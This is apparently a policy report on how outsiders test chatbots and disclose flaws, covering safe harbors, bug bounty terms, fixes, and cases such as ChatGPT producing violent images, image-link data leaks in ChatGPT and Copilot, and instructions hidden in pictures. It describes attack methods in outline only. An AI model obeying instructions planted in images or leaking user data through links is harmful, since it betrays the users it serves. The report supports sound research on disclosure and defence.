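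Britain has no equivalent of Article 55. The European Code's drafters remark that the UK AI Security Institute has recruited world-leading experts despite having no regulation to enforce. The institute therefore can't compel a provider to hand over test results. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. In the same month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator.

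China regulates the public product more directly than the American laws, which mostly leave it alone. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements apply even where no catastrophe is involved. But the assessment is for the authorities, and political content is one of their main concerns. It is about as hard for a Chinese customer as for an American one to find out how often altered photographs fool a chatbot.

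### Everyday failures and consumer protection law

The AI laws in the EU and the three states therefore usually do not require a provider to publish how often everyday failures such as misdescribed photographs, planted instructions and most jailbreaks occur, even if it knows the success rate of each attack.

Consumer protection law fills part of the gap, because it applies to what companies claim about any product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The RAISE Act leaves duties under other laws intact, so a developer can't answer a complaint about misleading advertising by pointing to its transparency report.

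One FTC case involved a problem similar to adversarial images. In December 2024 the commission accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that nobody could trick its system with a photograph or video. The company settled. A chatbot provider that advertised "blocks 98% of hostile pictures" could face a similar complaint if its test had used only plain requests and no altered images. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to draw such a complaint.

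Silence is harder to challenge, because a company generally doesn't deceive its customers merely by failing to publish a test result. But leaving out a fact may be deceptive if the omission makes the company's other claims misleading. If a provider knew about the medicine flaw and still promoted its chatbot to blind people as a reliable way to read medicine labels, the omission could well be deceptive. The case would be much weaker if the provider offered only a general assistant and warned that it makes mistakes. European and British consumer law also prohibits misleading claims and omissions, with different procedures and penalties.

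The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It has used this power against companies with poor data security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham on that basis. Selling a chatbot with a known and easily fixed weakness could arguably be unfair in the same way. The argument seems reasonable when planted instructions lead to theft, but less convincing when an attack only makes the chatbot misdescribe a coffee cup.

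These powers work best after something has gone wrong or a company has made a specific false claim. A successful case might lead to a fine, a refund or a ban on repeating the claim, but customers still wouldn't learn from these how the current version performs. Consumer law may also discourage disclosure, since a precise figure is easier to challenge as misleading than a general reassurance. SB 53 reduces this problem for statements about catastrophic risk by protecting developers who make them reasonably and in good faith. But a cautious lawyer might advise the provider to publish no figure for the medicine flaw.

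## How can outsiders test a chatbot and report what they find?

A provider with no legal duty to publish its attack results can keep quiet about a flaw, but an outsider who finds the same flaw might publish it. However, the terms of service of most chatbots forbid the kind of testing needed to find such flaws. Large providers invite reports of security flaws and pay for some of them, but they offer much less to someone who gets a chatbot to give a harmful answer or misread a picture.

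### Why testers worry about permission

A tester has to try jailbreaking a chatbot to learn how easily it can be done, and this usually breaks rules that every customer accepts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited this kind of research. A provider could close the tester's account or sue.

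The researchers knew of colleagues who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. It gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its pictures plagiarised existing work. Lost subscription fees soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and a ban harms an academic far more if other projects depend on the same account.

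Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. They admit they heard from people who went ahead with safety research, not from those who gave up, so nobody can tell how many studies never happened. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and academics have published many jailbreak studies since. The threat may have more effect on what people choose to test than on whether they test at all. Longpre and colleagues mention that researchers might stick to milder attacks, or to text instead of pictures, which would leave multimodal chatbots less thoroughly tested.

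Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It isn't clear how this applies to tricking a chatbot that anyone may use. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted work. OpenAI has already alleged that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, when it tried to have the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed.

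Criminal charges seem less likely, because the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But this is only a policy, and the department's definition refers to testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which fits a flaw that exposes passwords better than one that produces harmful answers. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has urged the department to extend the policy to AI research.

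### Legal and technical safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues split it into two commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to use either of the two American laws against these researchers and waives any terms of service that would forbid their work. Under the technical safe harbor, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, to review account suspensions openly, and to restore accounts it closed by mistake.

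In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, avoid harming users or looking at private data, and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues want both commitments to cover any output the usage policy forbids. Existing safe harbors at the time mostly covered conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

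Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that researchers should be able to justify their conduct in court against rules that the company published beforehand. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed either company by publishing a finding would depend on that company for protection. Longpre and colleagues argue that their condition wouldn't help malicious users, who would have broken the rules and lost the protection.

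That argument is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine what somebody did after the event. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a provider's monitoring has to react during the conversation, when a researcher asking for weapon instructions looks just like an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them their own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, they suggest, the provider could run an appeals process with published criteria and a deadline for answering.

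Special access and appeals both have drawbacks. A provider might grant access only to a few friendly partners, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and an appeal comes after the suspension has interrupted the work. Special access may also be a poor way to test a deployed system if it exempts testers from the account monitoring that ordinary users face.

No company can protect a researcher from prosecution. In some countries, creating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so researchers could break the law by testing chatbots that produce images. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

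### Who offers protection now

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope somewhat ambiguous.

In the May 2026 policy for its public bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic therefore decides who qualifies, though it says it will generally presume good faith if people follow the rules. The programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Anthropic invites people to email it about those problems, but they can't be sure that the legal promise applies to them. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close a tester's account.

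Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* provide a safe harbor for "good-faith security research" that follows its bounty terms, but that phrase may not cover attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Google's position was unclear even in 2024, when the text and the table in Longpre and colleagues' survey seemed to disagree on whether it had a safe harbor.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text covering jailbreak research that its client companies can adopt. According to HackerOne's guide, the text covers safety bypasses, unintended outputs and weak robustness. A company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. Those terms meet the main objection from 2024. But each company has to opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional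 security research by default. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the field for the AI version is blank.

### From finding to publication

Suppose a university researcher, and not the provider, discovers the medicine flaw, in which faint noise on a photograph makes the chatbot misread the dose on the box. If everything goes well, her report passes through six steps:

1. **Finding.** She repeats the attack to estimate how often it works, tries the same photographs without noise, and records the date, product and settings.
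2. **Private notice.** She sends the provider her evidence and proposes a date for publication.
3. **Triage.** The provider's staff try to reproduce the error, check whether somebody has already reported it, and decide how serious it is and which team should deal with it.
4. **Fix.** The provider might retrain the model, add a filter, or change the app so that it tells users to check doses themselves.
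5. **Retest.** She tries the original pictures again, along with new ones, in case the provider has blocked only her examples.
6. **Publication.** She publishes on the agreed date, preferably with the provider's account of what it changed.

In coordinated disclosure, software researchers report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after an agreed time. The private period gives the company time to work on a fix before publication alerts attackers. The deadline matters as much, because a company that can postpone publication forever has little reason to hurry. AI researchers have also borrowed bug bounties and safe harbors from software security.

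Chatbots don't fit this process very well. A conventional software flaw is often in a few lines of code. A programmer corrects them, the company releases a numbered update, and customers can see whether they have installed it. When a chatbot misreads a medicine box, the error arises from a very large set of learned numbers rather than a single line of code. A change that stops one picture from fooling the chatbot may leave similar pictures working or make the chatbot worse at something else.

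Attacks on chatbots also work only some of the time. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection against its agents only if the attack works in at least half of attempts. This rule is convenient for staff who have to reproduce the attack, but it excludes one that works one time in five. Somebody who tried such an attack on ten people's agents would have about an 89% chance of hijacking at least one, if the attempts were independent.

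The same arithmetic makes it hard to confirm a fix. If an attack worked one time in five, ten attempts would all fail about 11% of the time even if the provider had changed nothing. The researcher would need 21 failures in a row to bring that chance below 1%. The provider may also have updated the product for other reasons without announcing a version number, so she might not know whether the provider fixed the flaw deliberately or removed it by accident.

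An outsider who finds a flaw may not know who should receive the report. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI models, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in those models directly to OpenAI. But a person using Copilot sees only the final answer. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter, the model or the interface produced a refusal. It is just as hard to tell which of them let an attack through. If a pharmacy chain had built its own chatbot on the same model, the researcher would have three companies to contact, and each could reasonably think the problem was another's.

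### Three proposals for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same people, deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbors, and a better system for sharing reports among all the companies a flaw affects.

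Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe what the report form would record:

- the system that has the flaw
- the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the provider's policies that it violates
- tags that help staff decide what to deal with first
- for harmful or false outputs, how often they appear in response to relevant prompts

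The last item would bring a flaw report closer to a score that readers can interpret. A provider can measure its fix against a result such as "the chatbot misread 14 of 50 photographs with noise and none of 50 without", whereas a screenshot shows only that it misread one medicine box once. The form has to vary because, as Longpre and colleagues explain in their slides, the relevant information depends on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone is exploiting it deliberately. In 2025 they were still developing the form and asking for feedback.

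The disclosure programmes would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. Longpre and Appel want an interface through which researchers can report anonymously and stay in touch with the provider while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. They point out that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't let researchers do this.

Their third proposal addresses transferable flaws, which affect several providers. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

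Image attacks are a good example of why this might help. In *PHANTOM*, attacks that put the request inside the picture worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher who finds such an attack has to contact each company separately, as Anthropic asked people to do in an earlier disclosure policy. The researcher also can't know about every product built on those models. If only one company hears about the flaw and then announces its fix, attackers may learn of a weakness that the others still have.

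A central office would have its own risks. Its files would contain working attacks on many products, so thieves would want them. Providers might also worry about competitors learning of their weaknesses. The office would need funding, and if the money came from providers, it could be hard to refuse them extensions.

The case for these proposals rests more on experience in software security than on measurements of how AI flaws are reported. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer, but they give no figure. The 2025 paper has 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, so the idea also has support outside academia. Those organisations also include HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell disclosure programmes.

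### What the four providers accept and pay for

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders to break a chatbot's safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic began testing an invitation-only programme. It now runs a continuing one, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and OpenAI has a similar one. Both companies are looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

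OpenAI also announced a public programme for safety flaws in March (OpenAI, 2026). In July, it made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). Google opened a dedicated programme for AI flaws in October 2025. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives a lower maximum than Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, probably because the higher figure includes bonuses.

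| Programme | Scope | Payment | Secrecy | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000, less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement | None stated |
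| Anthropic, public bounty | Infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations | $100 for some minor reports; no other amounts stated | Silence until Anthropic confirms in writing | Acknowledgement within three business days |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for resolved jailbreaks | None stated |
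| Google, AI programme | Security flaws and abuse; no jailbreaks, prompt injection or alignment issues | Up to $30,000 | Not in the press reports | Not in the press reports |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws, including some attacks with altered inputs | $100 to $30,000 | Silence until the fix; exploit details for 30 days more | None guaranteed |

Of the four, only Microsoft clearly includes adversarial images in its published categories. It calls them "input perturbation" in its severity guide and rates them by their effect on security. An altered picture that let an attacker steal another user's data without the user clicking anything would be rated critical, and a complete report would normally earn $8,000. A picture that only makes Copilot misread a medicine box has no such effect, so Microsoft might treat it as a content problem. Researchers can report content problems under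 the label "AI derived harm", but these reports don't normally earn a bounty.

The researcher with the medicine box would also have trouble getting paid by the other three companies. Anthropic's public programme excludes hallucinations, and its private one covers biological threats. Google asks people to report content problems through the product's feedback function. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is hard to meet when the cause is spread across a whole model.

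The secrecy terms also differ from coordinated disclosure as software researchers understand it. In its public programme, Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish, but it asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation and sets itself no deadline. Microsoft denies the bounty to researchers who impose a timetable for the fix. In the private programmes, researchers agree not to publish without permission. Anthropic requires permission even for jailbreaks it has fixed, and for information about the models and the classifiers that guard them.

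These agreements are understandable for attacks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they also mean the public may never see the results of some of the best-paid testing of deployed safeguards. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a version that reflects the model and classifiers currently in use, access that most academics never get. A company could keep every jailbreak secret and still publish how many people tried, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded.

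### Why providers exclude most jailbreaks

According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a 2023 news report, one reason OpenAI gave for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty was that safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. That is true of many jailbreaks, and a bounty programme will be hard to run if its staff can't tell when they have finished with a report.

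Another reason is that many jailbreaks do little harm. OpenAI excludes those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers that were already available online. In 2025, Google explained more generally that it "cares deeply" about these issues but doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for them.

Providers probably also worry about the number of reports, although they don't give this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks. Anyone can type a new variation on an old trick, and software can produce thousands. Anthropic's policy allows it to close unfounded reports written by AI, and Microsoft may suspend people who submit large numbers of reports that no human has checked. A standing offer of money for any jailbreak would attract many more such reports.

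Researchers who want broader programmes have a reasonable answer to each point. A flaw without a quick fix can still hurt people, and the provider needs to know how common the flaw is before deciding what research to do. A provider can reject trivial reports by setting a threshold for harm instead of excluding all jailbreaks. Microsoft already uses a similar approach when deciding which content problems to investigate, considering how detailed the answer is and whether the information was already available. Requiring a measured success rate would also discourage people from submitting one lucky screenshot.

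Payment matters less than the other parts of a disclosure programme. A provider can reasonably refuse to pay for every jailbreak, but it could still promise to acknowledge and track the report and take no action against the researcher's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty isn't such a threat, but a provider's legal promises may cover only research within the bounty's scope, in which case the exclusion removes legal protection as well as payment.

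### What to publish, and when

Researchers who have reported a flaw still have to decide how much to publish. They can describe only the type of attack, the products and the success rates. They can also add examples of hostile pictures and the replies, or release the code that produced them.

The more researchers release, the easier their work is to check and to copy. The code that Dong and colleagues released in 2023 was useful both to people checking their results and to anyone who wanted to fool a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had no shared rules for how much to release, and that some showed sensitive results only to close contacts. Such results are harder to reproduce and reach the public late, and people without those contacts may never hear of them.

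The decision can differ for each of the three. In the medicine case, a prompt description of the finding, even without pictures, would let people protect themselves by checking the dose on the box. The researcher could give examples to other academics who ask for them and hold back the code until the provider has had time to respond. If a jailbreak produces usable weapon instructions, users can do nothing to protect themselves, and one person who copied the method could cause a disaster. It then makes sense to keep the method private much longer, perhaps permanently, and to publish only that the safeguard failed and how often.

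Delaying publication is justified when the provider is working on a fix with a realistic date, or when other providers with the same flaw may not have heard of it yet. Waiting makes less sense when attackers already know the method, or when the provider hasn't answered or simply dislikes the publicity. A researcher can avoid an endless wait by agreeing on a date at the start and extending it only for a stated reason, but could lose the bounty under Microsoft's rule on timetables.

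Disclosure rules can also conflict with peer review, through which academics normally publish. Microsoft forbids participants in its bounty programme to disclose an unfixed flaw, even in a paper submitted for review or to a conference. A doctoral student who reports a flaw shortly before a conference deadline might have to choose between collecting the bounty and submitting the paper on time.

A provider may release a new version of a chatbot before even the usual 90-day wait ends. A researcher who reported a flaw in GPT-6 Astra on the day its card came out and waited the full period would have published in December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Her finding would still be useful if she tested the new version before publishing and reported both results.

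## What do providers do after a report, and do the fixes last?

In publicly known cases, fixes for image flaws often stopped the reported example but not close variants. Flaws in the software around a model seem easier to fix permanently, because a programmer can close the route the attack depends on. A fix also applies to one version of a product, and the next model may resist the same attack better or worse.

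### Five ways to respond

If the provider confirms the report about the medicine box, it has five main options, which it can combine. Providers rarely publish how long a fix took or how many harmless requests it blocked, so this table's entries for both are mostly rough estimates based on how each method works.

| Response | Likely speed | Variants it misses | Cost in wrongly refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
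| Block the known input | Hours | Almost anything altered | Close to none |
| Add or adjust a filter | Days to weeks | Attacks unlike the examples it learned from | Falls on harmless pictures that resemble attacks |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Kinds of attack missing from the training | Can spread to related topics |
| Change the product | Days to months | Attacks that take another route | Few refusals, but users may lose a function |
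| Accept the risk | Immediate | All of them | None |

The quickest response is to block the reported input. The provider can store a digital fingerprint of a hostile picture, or the wording of a prompt, and reject anything that matches. An exact fingerprint stops matching if a single pixel changes. Looser fingerprints also catch near-copies, but they won't match a new attack picture made by calculating fresh noise for a photograph of a different medicine box. A block still helps when thousands of people are copying one prompt from social media, and it should rarely affect anyone else.

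A filter covers a wider range of attacks. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained on examples to tell hostile inputs or forbidden outputs from ordinary ones. If the chatbot makes pictures, a filter on the output can examine the finished picture, whatever wording produced it. But an output filter can't do much about the medicine box, because "take two tablets" looks as harmless as "take one". Only a filter on the incoming photograph could notice that attack.

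That filter would also have to read pictures at least as well as the model it protects. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that the security company DeepKeep got hidden instructions past scanners that look for text in images. Distorting the text was enough to defeat the scanners, but the chatbots could still read it.

Filters do harm mainly by blocking ordinary pictures, which vastly outnumber hostile ones. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are hostile, and its filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter would stop 950 attacks but also block about 50,000 harmless pictures, so roughly 98% of the pictures it blocked would be harmless. The provider can make the filter less strict, but then more attacks get through.

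When a provider retrains the model, it uses examples of the attack paired with the answers it wants. This can cover variants that no filter anticipated, because the model learns to behave differently. Retraining takes longer because the provider has to check that nothing else got worse, and a model that learns to refuse one kind of picture may also start refusing harmless ones that look similar. Rewriting the system prompt is quicker, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests, as Opus 5's extra refusals with the consumer app's prompt suggest.

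A provider can also change the product so that an attack achieves less. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and to outside services. OpenAI introduced it for business customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. An instruction hidden in a picture might still fool the model, but the model would have fewer ways to send out the user's data, and rewording the instruction would not restore them. The setting removes some functions and protects only users who turn it on. In the medicine box case, the app could tell people to check the dose themselves, but that wouldn't help a blind user much.

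The provider can also leave the flaw unfixed. That may be reasonable when the harm is trivial, as with noise that makes a model mistake a panda for a cat, or when the attack works only on someone who has already switched off a protection.

### ChatGPT's violent pictures, May to July 2026

The best-documented recent case concerns pictures that ChatGPT makes, not pictures that it reads, so it says little about altered photographs. The finder was Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and therefore has something to gain when a famous product fails in public. The BBC investigated the case, and Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reprints its report. Mindgard gave its own account in Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*. Events went roughly as follows:

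- In early May 2026, Mindgard tested a prompt that people were sharing online because it produced odd, funny pictures. After a small change of wording, ChatGPT produced gore and scenes of sexual violence, although the prompt had asked for neither.
- The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI that month and got an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block easily.
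- The BBC contacted OpenAI, which said that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". According to Mindgard, further small changes still produced disturbing pictures.
- On 18 June, Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carried the BBC's story.
- As of 22 June, according to Malwarebytes, a security software company, OpenAI had apparently still not answered Mindgard's report.
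- On 14 July, Mindgard wrote that a follow-up test had found the same behaviour with only minor changes to the prompt, and that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

The evidence that variants kept working is fairly good. The BBC saw some of the pictures, and its report includes a redacted one that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt. There is much less evidence about how often the variants worked, because the published accounts don't give the number of attempts. OpenAI's safeguards may have cut the success rate from, say, 80% to 5%, or hardly changed it. In either case, Mindgard could truthfully say that the prompt still worked.

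Judging from outside the company, Mindgard suspects that OpenAI added a fairly simple classifier and left the model's underlying tendency to make such pictures unchanged. OpenAI told the BBC that it uses several layers of protection, combining automated systems with human review. The BBC understands that the company kept adding measures to make the model less likely to produce them.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also attributed part of the problem to prompts that referred to an attached picture when nobody had attached one. It was working on a change that would make ChatGPT ask for the missing picture instead of inventing it. That seems promising, because it would apply to every prompt that relies on a missing picture, however it's worded. Users who forgot to attach a photograph would only have to answer a question. But the change wouldn't alter what the model can draw, so a prompt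 that works some other way might still succeed.

Mindgard argues that a company that trains a model on offensive pictures can't expect guardrails to keep that material from resurfacing. This is plausible, but removing the material would also make the model worse at some legitimate tasks. OpenAI's rules allow extreme gore where appropriate in scientific, historical, news or artistic work, and a model trained without pictures of wounds would be poor at illustrating a first-aid manual.

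Mindgard says the same prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It found the problem on 11 June, reported it the next day, received an automated reply and published its findings on 14 July. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, according to *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard responded that repeated attempts succeed, and SpaceXAI did not comment. Mindgard and Axios could both be right if the attack works only some of the time, but neither gave counts, so the size of the problem is unknown.

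### Five other cases

ChatGPT used to display images from any website, which required sending that website a request. An attacker who got instructions into something ChatGPT read could make it put private data into the request. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the protection that OpenAI had finally added but called it "a bit weird". OpenAI had the app check whether each outside image was safe to show, rather than blocking them all. This lets people keep seeing outside images but only works if the check judges every link correctly.

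In January 2025 the security firm Aim reported a related flaw, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data through an image link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and announced it in June, saying that no customers had been affected. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to a lasting fix, because the leak depended on one route that Microsoft could close for everyone at once. That judgment is partly a guess, since it relies on the absence of later reports rather than on a retest.

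In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a picture could carry instructions that became readable only when software shrank the picture before passing it to the model. Google said this wasn't a security vulnerability in Gemini CLI, a tool for programmers and one of the affected products, because users would first have to override the default settings and declare that they trusted the input. It did add a clearer warning for people who switch that protection off. Its position is defensible for a programmers' tool, although people do override defaults that slow them down.

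Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier way to make ChatGPT produce pictures of real or invented people in sexualised positions. Mindgard found the method on 1 January, reported it on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June Mindgard's researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by another method.

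In the most recent case, DeepKeep found that instructions hidden in images worked on two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full control. DeepKeep, which sells protection against such attacks, told both companies what it had found. Davison mentions no reply from either and gives no success rates.

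| Flaw | Reported | Response | Fixed | Retest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, leak through image links | Before December 2023 | App checks each link | December 2023 | None known | Partial fix |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak through image links | January 2025 | Change on Microsoft's servers | May 2025 | None known | Apparently lasting |
| Gemini CLI, instructions that appear when a picture shrinks | By August 2025 | "Not a vulnerability"; clearer warning | No fix | Not applicable | Declined |
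| ChatGPT, sexualised pictures of people | 28 January 2026 | OpenAI said it had fixed it | By June 2026 | Mindgard only | Another method worked |
| ChatGPT, violent and sexual pictures | May 2026 | Automated reply, later new safeguards | June 2026 | Mindgard only | Variants worked |
| Grok, the same prompt | 12 June 2026 | Automated reply | None announced | Axios: repeated refusals | Disputed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models, hidden instructions | By July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None known | Unknown |

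Mindgard did most of the retesting in these cases itself. Axios ran the only other retest, on Grok, and its result contradicted Mindgard's. Mindgard waited only 22 days before publishing the January flaw and 32 days before publishing the Grok flaw, while researchers often allow 90. That gave the companies little time to do more than block the prompt or add a filter.

### Why published cases look worse than the average

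These seven cases can't show what share of fixes fail, because the public hears mainly about the ones that go wrong. Newspapers have little to report when a provider thanks a researcher and repairs a flaw within a week, and that researcher has much less reason to contact them than one who got only an automated reply. Security firms also choose which findings to publicise, and defeating a fix by changing a few words advertises a firm's skills better than finding that the fix held.

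Private bounty programmes require secrecy, so many successful fixes probably never become public. A provider could have repaired dozens of image flaws through these programmes without outsiders knowing.

Some failures also stay hidden, because people who get around a fix to misuse the product don't publish the result, and a flaw that nobody retests stays on record as fixed. Even so, outcomes in the public cases are probably worse than outcomes overall. The public cases do show that an attack can still work after a company says it has added safeguards.

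Wider evidence suggests that complete fixes for jailbreaks are rare. The BBC noted that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested. Rumman Chowdhury, an evaluation expert who took no part in Mindgard's work, described the contest as "a game of cat and mouse", in which better protections lead to more sophisticated ways around them. She said companies face a "mountainous" task because models don't understand intent or context. The British government said safeguards are improving but need more work.

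### When a new model replaces the old one

A provider may replace a chatbot's model within months of a fix. A filter or a change to the app can stay in place when that happens, but a fix made by retraining may be lost unless the provider trains the new model on the same examples.

Safeguards can carry over from one version of a model to the next, as they have with OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (21 April 2026) describes protections built on the same foundations as those of version 1.5. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes protections built on those foundations again, with additions for new risks. Keeping the safeguards doesn't guarantee the same level of safety, though. The newer generator makes more consistent edits and retains more of a picture's details, so a filter that worked well on the older generator's pictures may make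 more mistakes on the newer one's.

The best way to measure the effect of a new model is to run identical attacks on the old and new versions. Appen, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, has done this on a fairly large scale. In the first half of the study, reported in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), 26 experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts in American English that sought help with illegal activity (334 prompts), disinformation (136) or unethical behaviour (256). Half of the prompts included a picture, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy.

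Few of the pictures resembled the adversarial images in the tests of misdescription. In 211 of the 363 picture prompts, the image was harmless and the typed text was harmful. Another 89 put writing in the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The study therefore measures how models respond to hostile requests that involve pictures, and does not test faint, calculated noise.

In May and June 2025 the researchers sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus through developer interfaces. Seventeen people who didn't know which model had written an answer rated its harmfulness from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Later the same team sent the same prompts to four successors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twelve people rated those answers. Together the two rounds produced 82,256 ratings of 5,808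 answers, and the appendix of the follow-up gives these attack success rates:

| Older and newer model | Picture prompts, older | Picture prompts, newer | Text prompts, older | Text prompts, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 9% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 61% | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 47% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

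Picture prompts succeeded about three times as often against OpenAI's newer model as against its older one, and nearly four times as often against Anthropic's. They succeeded less often against the newer models from Mistral and Alibaba, whose older models had been much more vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the most resistant of the four newer models.

### A mistake in the published figures

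The follow-up's main text gives different numbers from its appendix for the older models. It puts the attack success rates for GPT-4o at 0.067 with picture prompts and 0.043 with text prompts, and both rates for Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 0.03. Its rates for the newer models match the appendix, at 0.274 and 0.262 for GPT-5 and about 0.19 to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main text also reports that text attacks on the GPT models became 4% less successful, which can't be right if the rate rose about 22 percentage points, from 0.043 to 0.262.

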